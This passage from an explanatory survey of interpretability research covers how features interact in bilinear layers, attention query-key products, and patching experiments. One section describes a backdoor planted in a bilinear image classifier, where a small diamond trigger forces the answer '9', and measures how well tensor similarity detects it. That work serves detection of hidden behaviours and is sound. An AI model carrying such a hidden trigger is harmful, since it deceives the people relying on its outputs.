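They then looked at the largest coefficients for the feature that promotes "good". Negation features had strong positive interactions with a group of sentiment features, but the coefficient of each feature with itself was negligible. The output feature therefore needs both a negation and a sentiment feature, much like an AND. A feature for the opposite sentiment interacted with negation with the opposite sign. These coefficients are far larger than most, since the coefficients of all pairs have a standard deviation of only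 0.004. Pearce and colleagues interpret this as a *sentiment-negation circuit*, which turns a push towards negative words into a push towards positive ones. (Their text describes the main group of sentiment features as negative in one paragraph and positive in the next, but only the first description fits that interpretation.)

A simplified version of the circuit is

y = s − 2sn

where s is +1 for positive sentiment and −1 for negative sentiment, and n is 1 after a negation and 0 otherwise. Without a negation, y equals s. With one, y equals −s. The residual stream already carries s past the layer, so the layer only has to add −2sn. The two opposite output features fit this well, because SAE activations can't be negative. One feature can represent the cases where −2sn equals +2, and the other the cases where it equals −2.

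A single bilinear neuron could compute the whole formula, since it factors as y = s(1 − 2n), but one of the two factors would need a constant term. Pearce and colleagues left such terms out of their language models and found that this did not harm performance.

An analysis of variance could miss the interaction in this formula. Suppose positive and negative sentiment are equally common, and 1% of tokens follow a negation, independently of sentiment. The best additive formula is then 0.98s, which explains 96% of the variance in y but predicts the wrong sign after every negation. The interaction is a crossover, so no increasing transformation of y can remove it.

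The eigenvalues also support the circuit. The interaction matrix of the feature that promotes "good" has two outliers, 0.62 and −0.66. Their terms form a difference of squares, which factors into a product of two weighted sums. The two directions in that product are almost perpendicular because the eigenvalues are nearly equal in size. As an idealised example, suppose sentiment and negation each have length 1, with one exactly halfway between the two eigenvectors and the other exactly halfway between the positive eigenvector and the reverse of the negative one. Either feature alone contributes 0.62 × ½ − 0.66 × ½ = −0.02. When both are present, their components along the negative eigenvector cancel, and the total is 0.62 × 2 = 1.24.

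This circuit evidence is unusual because it specifies the features, the layer and the size of each interaction, and the arithmetic inside the layer is not in doubt. An experiment that switched the two features on and off at the layer's input could only confirm the coefficients. But the coefficients can't show what later layers do with the result, or whether −2sn is the right size. If the layer added −sn instead, a negation would cancel the sentiment rather than reverse it. Pearce and colleagues report no experiment that removes the negation feature and checks whether the model's next word changes. They also say that they cherry-picked this circuit, so it doesn't show how common such circuits are.

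They did intervene on their image classifiers, by adding faint patterns to test images. They built these patterns from the weights alone, to activate eigenvectors for a chosen digit. The patterns made the classifier mistake other digits for the chosen one more often than the same patterns did with their pixels shuffled. So the eigenvectors affect the output of a one-layer network. This is harder to establish in a language model because other layers come afterwards.

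### How well a few eigenvectors predict a feature

Pearce and colleagues predicted the activation of the feature that promotes "good" from only its two outlying eigenvectors, with a correlation of 0.66. On tokens where the feature was active, the correlation was 0.76. After the best rescaling, the two eigenvectors explain about 58% of the variance on those tokens (0.76 squared). The remaining 42% comes from the other eigenvectors and from the SAE's own encoding.

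They repeated this for the output features of one layer, about two thirds of the way through, in each of the three models. On tokens where a feature was active, the correlation between its activation and the prediction from a single eigenvector averaged about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features. Pearce and colleagues conclude that the interactions behind large activations are *low-rank*, meaning that a few input directions account for most of them.

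This evidence is statistical. It is encouraging for anyone who wants to find more circuits, because a low-rank matrix is easier to study, but unlike the circuit, it isn't evidence that features multiply one another. If an eigenvector points along a single input feature, its term is that feature's activation squared, with no second feature involved. The term for an eigenvector that mixes fifty features contains the products of all 1,225 pairs, and the correlation doesn't show which of them matter. In the negation circuit, the coefficients ruled out the single-feature case, because the features' interactions with themselves were negligible.

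The correlations also depend on the SAE. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the output of one layer of the largest model, keeping the layer's weights fixed and training each SAE for twice as long as the one before. Between the shortest and longest runs, the average correlation with a two-eigenvector prediction rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. This shows that two eigenvectors don't predict just any direction well, so the high correlations are evidence about the features of a well-trained SAE. It also means that two SAEs with nearly the same reconstruction error can lead to very different conclusions about how simple a layer is.

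### Pairs that never meet

An exact coefficient can still be irrelevant. Sharkey points out that one feature's influence on another's effect matters only when both features are present at the same time. Researchers can't tell from the weights how often that happens, so they have to measure it on text.

Most pairs of features in a large dictionary have a coefficient that training did not specifically optimize. The small TinyStories model has 512 dimensions, so an SAE with four times as many features has 2,048, which form about 2.1 million pairs for each output feature. A symmetric 512 × 512 matrix with only 131,328 independent entries determines all of these pairs' coefficients, so many of them must be side effects of others, as with PolySAE's shared directions. On any one token, 30 active features form only 435 pairs, about 0.02% of the total.

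Sharkey therefore suggests prioritizing pairs that have a large coefficient and often occur together. Large coefficients alone can be informative, though. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg trained a one-layer transformer on TinyStories and studied how its bilinear layer predicts an opening quotation mark. They looked at pairs of the current token and an earlier token that an attention head brings forward. For one head, 99 of the 100 largest weights were for a verb such as "say", "shout" or "whisper" paired with a comma or a colon. These pairs clearly occur in stories. The analysis also used the tokens themselves as features, so it didn't depend on an SAE.

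With SAE features, the coefficients describe only the part of the input that the SAE reconstructs. If e is the part it misses, the layer also computes eᵀQe and the product of e with every active feature, terms that no list of feature pairs includes. Normalisation before the layer divides every product by the square of the residual stream vector's size. The ratios between the coefficients stay the same, but a pair's contribution varies from token to token even when its two activations don't.

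### Several layers at once

Stacking bilinear layers multiplies the order of the interactions. Suppose one layer multiplies a negation feature by a sentiment feature and writes the result to the residual stream. If the next layer multiplies that result by a sarcasm feature, three features interact, although each layer combined only two things. Two bilinear layers can combine up to four features, and six can combine up to 64. Attention raises the order further. In a bilinear version of attention, which replaces the softmax with a product of two scores, each head's output is a polynomial of degree five. A six-layer transformer with bilinear attention and bilinear MLPs is then a polynomial of degree one million.

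Writing out all the terms of such a polynomial is impossible. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg instead tried a tree of eigenvectors, in which each eigenvector of a later layer serves as the output direction for the layer before. This worked for two layers of a digit classifier, but the number of branches grows as the model's dimension raised to the number of layers. With 512 dimensions and six layers, each output has about 10¹⁶ branches. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg don't expect the method to scale to large models without improvement.

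Some questions about the whole polynomial can be answered without listing its terms. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) introduces *tensor similarity*, which compares two bilinear networks by the cosine similarity of their full sets of symmetrised coefficients. The method processes one layer at a time without building the full sets, so the number of stored weights grows only in proportion to depth. Tensor similarity equals 1 only if the two networks compute the same function up to a positive scaling factor. With the weighting used in the paper, it also equals the average agreement of the networks' outputs on inputs from a Gaussian distribution.

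They tested it on a hidden behaviour. A bilinear classifier learned to read digits in photographs of house numbers, and then to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the corner. The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed the same. To see whether a measure noticed the change, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues saved copies of the network before and after this training. They subtracted the average similarity across the two groups of copies from the average similarity within each group. A larger difference means a clearer separation:

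| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |
| Direct comparison of weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, coefficients for "9" only | 0.43 |

The outputs give the clearest signal, but only to someone who already knows the trigger. Tensor similarity needs no images and narrows the change down to the digit 9. This is an advantage over variance explained, which would give no weight to a trigger that never appears in the data. But tensor similarity also gives weight to many combinations that no real image contains, because Gaussian inputs include them.

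Tensor similarity is also a single number for a whole network or one of its outputs. It is computed entirely from weights, but it is closer to statistical evidence than to a circuit because it doesn't identify the inputs that combine to produce the "9". Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are better at detecting changes than at attributing them to particular components. They also applied the measure to a two-layer language model with bilinear attention, where it distinguished stages of training that other measures did not clearly separate.

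### Gated layers in deployed models

Few language models in use have bilinear layers. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 all use SwiGLU, a type of gated MLP. If g is the weighted sum that goes through the nonlinear function (the gate) and h is the other one, each neuron computes

h × g × sigmoid(g)

where the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 for very negative numbers to 1 for very positive ones. When g is large and positive, the neuron outputs almost exactly gh, just like a bilinear neuron. When g is large and negative, it outputs almost nothing. Near zero, its output is about gh/2 + g²h/4, and the second term contains products of three features.

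The coefficients of a bilinear layer with the same weights would therefore be nearly right for a SwiGLU neuron, but only on tokens where the gate is wide open. Whether it is open depends on all the active features, a dependence that bilinear layers were meant to avoid. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that suppressing the gate's large positive values in trained models made them perform worse. This suggests that the models rely on the range where their neurons nearly multiply, but it doesn't identify any features that they multiply. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a layer with a nonlinear gate has no exact equivalent of the matrices B. A polynomial approximation, like those for ordinary MLPs, would again depend on assumptions about the input.

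Another option is to convert an existing model by fine-tuning. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg had some success with this, although the survey says that a bilinear layer requires training from scratch. They started from TinyLlama-1.1B, a SwiGLU model trained on 3 trillion tokens. Its gate function is g × sigmoid(βg) with β = 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, so the gate becomes linear and the layer bilinear. They set β to zero at once in one run and lowered it gradually in another, and both runs had reached the same loss after about 105 million tokens. In the longer study, Pearce and colleagues trained for 400 million tokens, about 0.013% of the original amount. The converted model's loss was then about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept its original gates and received the same extra training.

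That is a small drawback for a model with readable MLP weights. But the converted model may work differently from the original even if its loss is similar. A circuit in the bilinear version is a hypothesis about the original, and researchers would still have to test it there, for instance by altering the corresponding features. Neither paper reports comparing the two models in this way.

Developers could also use bilinear layers from the start. In Pearce and colleagues' six-layer TinyStories models, the bilinear version had a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU after the same number of passes through the data. With equal training time, the losses were nearly the same (1.337 and 1.336). Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained 500-million-parameter models on web text and replaced the attention as well as the MLPs. The modified model needed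 about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Given several caveats, Riggs's personal estimate ranges from 15% worse to 10% better. All these models are far smaller than deployed systems, so the effect on performance at that scale is unknown.

A compromise is to keep a nonlinear gate but choose one that preserves the structure of the weights. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025) proposes a gate that computes g/(1 + |g|/2), apart from a small offset. Unlike SwiGLU's gate, it treats positive and negative values alike. On handwritten digits, the most important eigenvectors of a layer with this gate had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear layer, and less important ones stayed above 0.5. The network with this gate also had a lower test loss than the bilinear network (0.083 compared with 0.143),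 although both classified about 97.8% of the test images correctly.

The similar eigenvectors show that the two networks learned similar weights, but the same weights compute a different function in each. Doubling both g and h multiplies a bilinear neuron's output by four. With Abohwo and Mosen's gate, raising both from 1 to 2 multiplies the output by about three, and raising both from 10 to 20 multiplies it by only about 2.2, because the gate levels off at 2. The eigenvectors therefore describe the new layer only approximately, and least accurately where activations are large. On TinyStories, a four-layer model with this gate had a loss of 1.902, compared with 1.904 for SwiGLU and 1.907 for a bilinear layer, but these differences are too small to rank the three without repeated runs. Abohwo and Mosen examined eigenvectors only in their image classifiers, so whether the gate keeps a language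 model's interactions readable is unknown.

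## Evidence from tracing single prompts

Analyzing the weights produces a coefficient even for pairs of features that never occur together, whereas tracing covers only the features active on one prompt. Tracing also works on models without bilinear layers, because their attention scores contain products, but Anthropic's tracing method originally left those products out.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

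An *attribution graph* describes how a model reached its output on one prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the model's MLP layers with transcoders and ran the prompt. The graph's nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the likely outputs and the *errors* (the parts of each layer's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce). Each edge measures how much one node contributes to another. A feature's incoming edges add up to its total input, apart from a constant.

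The contributions add up only because the method holds the nonlinear steps between features fixed. Kamath and colleagues describe the main technique, freezing the attention pattern. The researcher records the attention weights from the original run and treats them as constants, so each head moves information in fixed proportions.

In a simple example, an attention head divides its attention between two tokens. The first token's score is 2qk, where q and k are the activations of a query-side and a key-side feature, and the second token's score is 0. The first token carries a feature with activation v and the second carries nothing, so the head outputs v times the attention weight on the first token. If all three activations are 1, the output is 0.88. Setting either q or k to 0 lowers it to 0.5. The attribution graph has one edge of 0.88, from v to the output, and no edge for q or k.

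For many prompts, this omission removes the part worth explaining. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues) gives the example of a multiple-choice question, where the interesting step is how the model chooses which answer to attend to.

### Conjunctions in a graph of sums

A graph made of sums can contain a conjunction, meaning a feature that is active only when two others are, because a transcoder feature can behave like the threshold unit described earlier. Suppose two features each contribute 0.8, the constant is −1 and the threshold is 0. The transcoder feature's activation is 0.6 with both inputs and 0 with either one alone, so the four-run formula gives an interaction of 0.6. If the constant is 0, the activation is 1.6 with both and 0.8 with either one alone, and the interaction is 0. The graph has the same two edges of 0.8 in both cases, so finding a conjunction requires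 looking at the constant or at other prompts.

To study the lookup-table features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add numbers, Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activation on a grid, with one number along each axis. A feature that depends on only one of the numbers appears as stripes. The feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 appears as isolated points, which no sum of horizontal and vertical stripes can reproduce.

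This is strong evidence of an interaction because the grid includes the cases in which only one of the two digits is present. In the transcoder, the interaction comes from a threshold rather than a product, but on/off inputs like these digits can't distinguish the two.

### Splitting an attention score into products

Kamath and colleagues added the missing products with a method they call *QK attribution* (for query and key). They write the residual stream vector at each of the two positions as a sum of features, a constant b and an error:

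query vector = Σ aᵢdᵢ + b + e

key vector = Σ a′ⱼdⱼ + b + e′

A matrix W combines the head's query and key weights, and the score is the query vector times W times the key vector. Multiplying this out gives

score = Σ aᵢa′ⱼ(dᵢᵀWdⱼ) + terms that contain b, e or e′

The algebra resembles that of a bilinear layer, but the two factors come from different positions. A "Mary" feature at the query and an "aunt" feature at the key therefore generally have a different coefficient than "aunt" at the query and "Mary" at the key.

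A term that multiplies a feature by b depends on that feature alone, so it isn't an interaction. The researcher sorts all the terms by size and reads the feature descriptions for the largest ones. If 100 features are active at each position, one head has 10,000 products of features for each pair of positions.

If the model normalises the residual stream before the head reads it, each feature's direction must first pass through a linear approximation of that step. Many models also use *rotary embeddings*, which rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on their positions. The score then contains positional information that isn't in the residual stream and that W alone doesn't capture.

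### Linking heads to the graph

A large score matters for the output only if the head carries something relevant. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate a *head loading*, the amount that each head contributes to an edge of the graph:

loading = aₛaₜ(dₜᵀOVdₛ) × attention weight

Here s is the source feature at the attended position, and t is the feature it influences at the query position. The matrices V and O describe what the head reads and writes.

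This calculation would be impractical in the original graphs, where an edge can span many layers. With 16 heads per layer, information can cross each layer in 17 ways, through any one head or past them all, so there are about two trillion paths across ten layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by describing the residual stream with sparse autoencoder features at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. However, effects through the MLP layers are then no longer linear, so the edges may be valid only for the prompt in question.

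A head's effect involves at least three features, but softmax keeps it from being an exact three-way product. In the two-token example, a head that multiplied v by the score itself would output 2vqk, so doubling any of the three activations would double the output. With softmax, the third-order interaction of v, q and k is 0.38, and doubling q raises it only to 0.48, because an attention weight can't exceed 1.

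### Aunt Sally and Aunt Mary Sue

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the original attribution graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output "Sally". That edge is correct but doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word. QK attributions traced the attention to a match on names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this explanation by steering roughly 3–10% of heads.

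Kamath and colleagues had to steer surprisingly many heads for one repeated name. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads start attending to it and compensate. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't steering, they got the same effect by steering fewer than half as many heads.

Another possible reason is that one behaviour is spread over several heads. Jermyn and colleagues trained a replacement for attention layers in which each feature could use a mixture of heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. This is statistical evidence, and no circuit has yet confirmed it. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) still had no confirmed example of a behaviour spread over heads in a real language model.

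The model can recognise "Sally" as an aunt's name only if information about "Aunt" has reached the "Sally" token. The edges between the two tokens mostly connect an "Aunt" feature to a feature for "the last token was Aunt", and the same few heads carry nearly all the strong edges. In those heads, the largest products pair a "first name" feature on the query side with a "title preceding name" feature on the key side. The intervention described above tests the later step, in which the model retrieves the name.

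A longer name reveals more of the score's structure. When the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", Haiku continues with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two separate matches:

| Query-side feature | Key: "token after 'Mary'" | Key: "name of aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | strong | weak |
| "Name of aunt or uncle" | weak | strong |

They conclude that the table of products has a rank of at least two. Each entry in a rank-one table is a number for its row times a number for its column, so if both diagonal entries were strong, the other two couldn't both be weak. A single query direction paired with a single key direction therefore can't produce this pattern. The actual scores also contain other products, including one between the query side's constant and general name features.

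The two matches contribute independently to the score, but they interact in the attention weight. If "Sue" and twenty other tokens start with a score of 0 and each match adds 2 to the score of "Sue", the attention weight on "Sue" is 0.05 with neither match, 0.27 with one and 0.73 with both, so each match raises the weight more when the other is present.

### The opposite of small

Haiku completes the French sentence *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is '") with "grand". The original graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large" but didn't show what reverses the meaning. Head loadings trace these edges to a limited set of heads.

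When Kamath and colleagues inhibited "opposite" features on the query side, the model became much less likely to say "large" in French and began to predict "petit" itself or synonyms such as "faible". Inhibiting "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. These results fit a three-way interaction in which "opposite" and "adjective" help direct the head's attention and the head then turns "small" into "large".

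The last ingredient has independent support. The forum post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* examines only the matrices O and V and finds heads in several models that map words to their opposites, such as "hot" to "cold". Those matrices show what a head would write if it attended to an adjective, but not how the "opposite" feature affects whether it attends.

### Checking whether a banana is yellow

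When prompted to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", Haiku outputs "Yes", and when "red" replaces "yellow", it outputs "No". Two groups of attention heads seem to check directly whether the stated colour matches the banana. In the *concordance heads*, the product of the "yellow" and "banana" features raises the attention score and the product of "red" and "banana" lowers it. In the *discordance heads*, the signs are reversed. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of that.

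To test this, the researchers strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one on the query side of both groups of heads, leaving the text unchanged. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also reverse an answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" took stronger steering, perhaps because several things have to match before a statement counts as correct.

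The same heads also distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. A query-side feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 interacts with "5" or "6" on the key side. This makes it less likely that the mechanism is specific to fruit.

This is one of the clearer interactions in Haiku because "yellow" raises or lowers a score depending on what it is paired with. However, the intervention changed only the colour. Repeating it with a strawberry, for which "red" should be concordant, would show whether the colour's effect depends on the fruit.

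### Choosing the correct answer

In the multiple-choice example, Haiku has to pick the year the Second World War ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The heads that carry "B" to the answer respond to a "correct answer" feature on the key side. One large term multiplies this feature by the query side's constant, so the heads favour correct answers in any context. A second term, which unlike the first is an interaction, multiplies it by features indicating that the model needs to give a multiple-choice answer.

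Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B, first alone and then while strengthening it on option A or C. Steering changed the model's answer, and they regard the mechanism as validated. They couldn't fully explain how the model recognises 1945 as correct. Features for the end of the war contribute, but error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

A "correct answer" feature can't fully explain how models answer multiple-choice questions. A transformer processes each token without access to later ones, so if the question comes after the options, no option can carry such a feature in general. The forum post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* reports that, in three Llama 3 models, nearly the same heads contributed most to the right answer whether the question or the options came first. The largest model, Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct,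 answered 98.6% of a set of easy science questions correctly with the question first and 91.8% with the options first.

This is good evidence that those models have another way to choose. It doesn't contradict the Haiku result, because the question came first in that prompt. The same heads could also take part in both mechanisms, as the post acknowledges.

### When a refusal feature interferes

A follow-up study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examines the multiple-choice mechanism across 129 questions with two options. When researchers put a statement of harmful intent before each question, Haiku's accuracy fell from 100% to 48.1%. In 93% of cases, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one, which suggests that the model usually recognised the right answer but didn't select it.

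The interference came from a different pair of features. A query-side feature labeled "refuse and redirect" interacted negatively with key-side features for harmful phrases, which lowered the attention score of the correct option. Its interaction with the "correct answer" feature was negligible. In one typical head, the interaction between the refusal and harmful-phrase features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random pairs. If interaction strengths follow a bell curve, about one pair in 3,000 would be that low. A large dictionary contains many such pairs, so the interventions are more convincing evidence than the ranking.

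Weakening "refuse and redirect" restored accuracy to 93%, as did weakening it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads. Removing the harm feature from the correct answer didn't consistently restore accuracy, although it should have, because a product is zero whenever either factor is zero. Strengthening the harm feature on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%.

Anthropic suggests that several harm features may have the same effect, so removing one leaves the others in place. Error terms also interact with the refusal feature. The experiments support a negative interaction between harm and refusal in these heads, but a single product of two features is probably too simple to describe it.

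### Competition between tokens

A list of products can mislead even when every product is correct. Attention depends on the differences between scores, so a term that adds the same amount to every token's score has no effect on where the head attends. The product of a query-side feature and the key side's constant is such a term, unless normalisation or positional rotation makes it vary between tokens, and it could be the largest term in the list.

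Kamath and colleagues calculate products for all the competing tokens, but have to inspect them by hand to find those that keep attention away from the alternatives. They also leave positional effects in the induction example for future work. If a text mentions two aunts, the model may need to prefer the one mentioned more recently.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, a tracing method that deals with both problems. ACC++ first applies the rotary embeddings to the residual stream vectors, so one matrix per head gives the correct score at any position. It then breaks that matrix into pairs of query and key directions, and splits each residual stream vector into the outputs of earlier heads and layers. Each combination of an output and a direction is a candidate *signal*. ACC++ ranks the candidates by their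 estimated effect on the attention weight after softmax, and removes them one by one until the weight falls below a threshold.

Franco and colleagues tested this on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The average circuit had 215 connections in Gemma-2 2B, down from 7,086 under an earlier version of the method, and 154 in GPT-2 Small, down from 639. Softmax is only part of the reason for the smaller circuits, because the new version also defines its candidate signals more narrowly. Removing some of the selected signals often affected the model's performance while barely changing the residual stream vector.

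They also used one language model to describe each signal and another to check whether the description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random text. The descriptions passed this check for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B, so a large share of signals remains hard to interpret.

ACC++ removes signals from either the query side or the key side, so each test shows what matters on one side while the other stays fixed. Unlike a QK attribution, it doesn't identify a pair of learned features. It also shows how much circuits can vary between similar prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit depended strongly on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M it depended on smaller changes in wording.

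### Finding the products by averaging

Averages over many prompts can also reveal the products in an attention score. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do this without a dictionary of learned features. They start from a property that might cause attention, such as belonging to the requested category, and collect pairs of query vectors q and key vectors k that match in this property and pairs that don't. Ideally, everything else is the same in both groups. They then compute

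ΔC = average of qkᵀ over matching pairs − average of qkᵀ over non-matching pairs

The table qkᵀ contains the product of every entry of q with every entry of k. Its diagonal sums to the attention score, apart from a fixed scaling factor. Lee and colleagues split ΔC into pairs of directions, one for queries (u) and one for keys (v), and each pair has a strength σ. They measure how many dimensions the property takes up by counting the pairs needed to capture 99% of ΔC's squared size.

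Each pair adds σ(u · v) to the average difference in score, so even a strong pair contributes nothing if its two directions are perpendicular. This is why it matters that queries and keys with the same property lined up in Lee and colleagues' plots.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small attention heads they had trained to match two hidden variables. It recovered the correct number of dimensions for both variables when the head had enough dimensions to keep them separate. When they swapped both variables between two keys, all the attention moved from one key to the other. In heads with too few dimensions, the variables overlapped and the method did not separate them properly.

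Some attention heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct pick out the items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, including fruits and animals, took up a single dimension. Swapping the keys' components in this five-dimensional space moved much of the attention to an item from another category, far more than swapping random components did. Some attention stayed where it was, so the heads must also use something that the method missed.

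A second task is closer to "Aunt Mary Sue". The prompt lists nine objects and their boxes, then asks which box contains one of them, such as the jam. An attention head can find the box by the object's identity or by its place in the list. Lee and colleagues found a space for identity, usually with nine or ten dimensions, and a space for order with two or three. Swapping either component alone moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

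Contrastive covariance and QK attribution both revealed separate matches that add up in one head's score, and both leave part of the score unexplained. The agreement is encouraging but indirect, because the two studies used different models and tasks and measured different outcomes. Lee and colleagues tracked where attention moved, while Kamath and colleagues mostly tracked the model's answer. Running both methods on the same head would be a better test. Contrastive covariance also requires a researcher to name the property in advance, so it would probably not have revealed the refusal feature in Haiku.

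### The same head on other text

A trace explains what a head did on one prompt, which may be a small part of what it does. Luger and colleagues built an interactive tool, HeadVis, to compare a head's behaviour across a broad sample of text. One head in Haiku was already known from a circuit that measures line width, where it attends from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis showed that it also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776".

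When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. The products for individual years had suggested a rule for all years from 1000 to 1999, and neither those products nor the attention patterns on single examples had shown the limit.

The head that selects multiple-choice answers seemed to do something related in ordinary text, although none of its strongest examples there were multiple-choice questions. On the key side it responds to features that mark content as relevant, such as the "correct answer" feature, and on the query side to features that indicate that the model is about to produce such content. Features for other kinds of relevant content are nearly perpendicular to the "correct answer" feature in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. Luger and colleagues think the head may have a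 single general function, though they examined only a handful of examples and don't yet have a description precise enough to test.

A third head attends to things that don't belong. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and wrongly place them all in one country. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any city in that country. Picking one of the five at random would give about 20%.

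They then compared the head's query vectors for countries with its key vectors for cities, after subtracting the average query from each query and the average key from each key. Taking the dot product of the results removes the main effects from the score and leaves only the interaction:

(q − q̄) · (k − k̄) = q · k − q̄ · k − q · k̄ + q̄ · k̄

Luger and colleagues report this as a cosine similarity, which also removes differences in vector length. It averaged −0.47 for a country and its own cities and +0.01 for a country and cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so the head's weights reverse the sign of the similarity.

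This mechanism was harder to recognise in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an apparently irrelevant "a", with a weight of 0.87. The largest product paired an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambian feature on "a". An earlier head had copied the Zambian feature there from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08. Substituting each of 51 other African countries gave a median weight of 0.27, so a mismatch with Zambia increases attention but doesn't fully explain the original 0.87.

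## Evidence from changing two features at once

In most of the steering experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers changed a feature on the query side or the key side, but not both. This can show that the feature matters, but to show that its effect depends on a second feature, they would have to change each feature separately and then both together.

### From four runs to a grid

The direct test applies the four-run formula to two features inside the model. A non-zero result shows that the features interact on the prompt tested, but not necessarily by multiplication, because a threshold or a minimum can give the same four outputs.

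Intermediate strengths can tell them apart. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) gives each of two interventions its own strength, s and r, between 0 and 1. The output is then a surface Ψ(s, r), with the four runs at its corners, and

interaction = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ (∂²Ψ / ∂s∂r) ds dr

The expression in brackets is the *mixed derivative*, the rate at which the first intervention's effect changes as the second gets stronger. The four runs give only its total over the square, but extra runs at intermediate strengths show where in the square the interaction arises.

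Take two features with activations a and b, each set to 0, 0.5 or 1, which makes nine runs. The table applies the four-run formula to each quarter of the square, and then to the whole square:

| Range of a | Range of b | ab | ReLU(a + b − 1) | min(a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
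| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three functions have an interaction of 1 over the whole square. The product spreads it evenly over the quarters, while the threshold unit concentrates it where a + b crosses 1 and the minimum where a and b are equal. A real experiment would need more than three strengths, because a threshold elsewhere would move the interaction to other quarters and a smooth activation function would spread it out.

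The result also depends on where the researcher measures. In the earlier example of a two-token attention head, one token's score was 2qk and the other's was 0. The four quarters of the score are equal, as they should be for a product. The four quarters of the attention weight, which is computed by softmax, are 0.12, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.04. A researcher who looked only at the weight, or at the model's final answer, could wrongly conclude that the two features don't multiply.

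### Corrupting and restoring

Researchers usually intervene on one component at a time. The standard method is *activation patching*, which copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions. A researcher can *corrupt* a component, by copying its activation from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt, and see whether the right answer disappears. Or the researcher can *restore* it, by copying the clean activation into the corrupted run, and see whether the right answer comes back. (The usual names are noising and denoising.)

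Suppose the output is 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise, and that it depends on two components, A and B. If the right answer requires both (an AND gate), corrupting either one lowers the output from 1 to 0. When both are corrupted, restoring only A leaves the output at 0 because B is still corrupted. If either component is enough (an OR gate), corrupting only A leaves the output at 1 because B still works, but restoring only A when both are corrupted raises the output from 0 to 1.

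A search that only restores components one at a time will miss both inputs to an AND gate, and one that only corrupts them one at a time will miss both inputs to an OR gate. Even when a search finds both inputs, the sum of their separate effects can overstate their joint effect. Corrupting either input to an AND gate lowers the output by 1, for a sum of 2, but corrupting both also lowers it by only 1.

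Comparing the two directions gives the interaction:

[F(A, B) − F(B)] − [F(A) − F(neither)]

The first bracket is the effect of corrupting A, and the second is the effect of restoring it. Removing the brackets gives the four-run formula. The result is +1 for the AND gate, −1 for the OR gate, and 0 for two components whose effects add.

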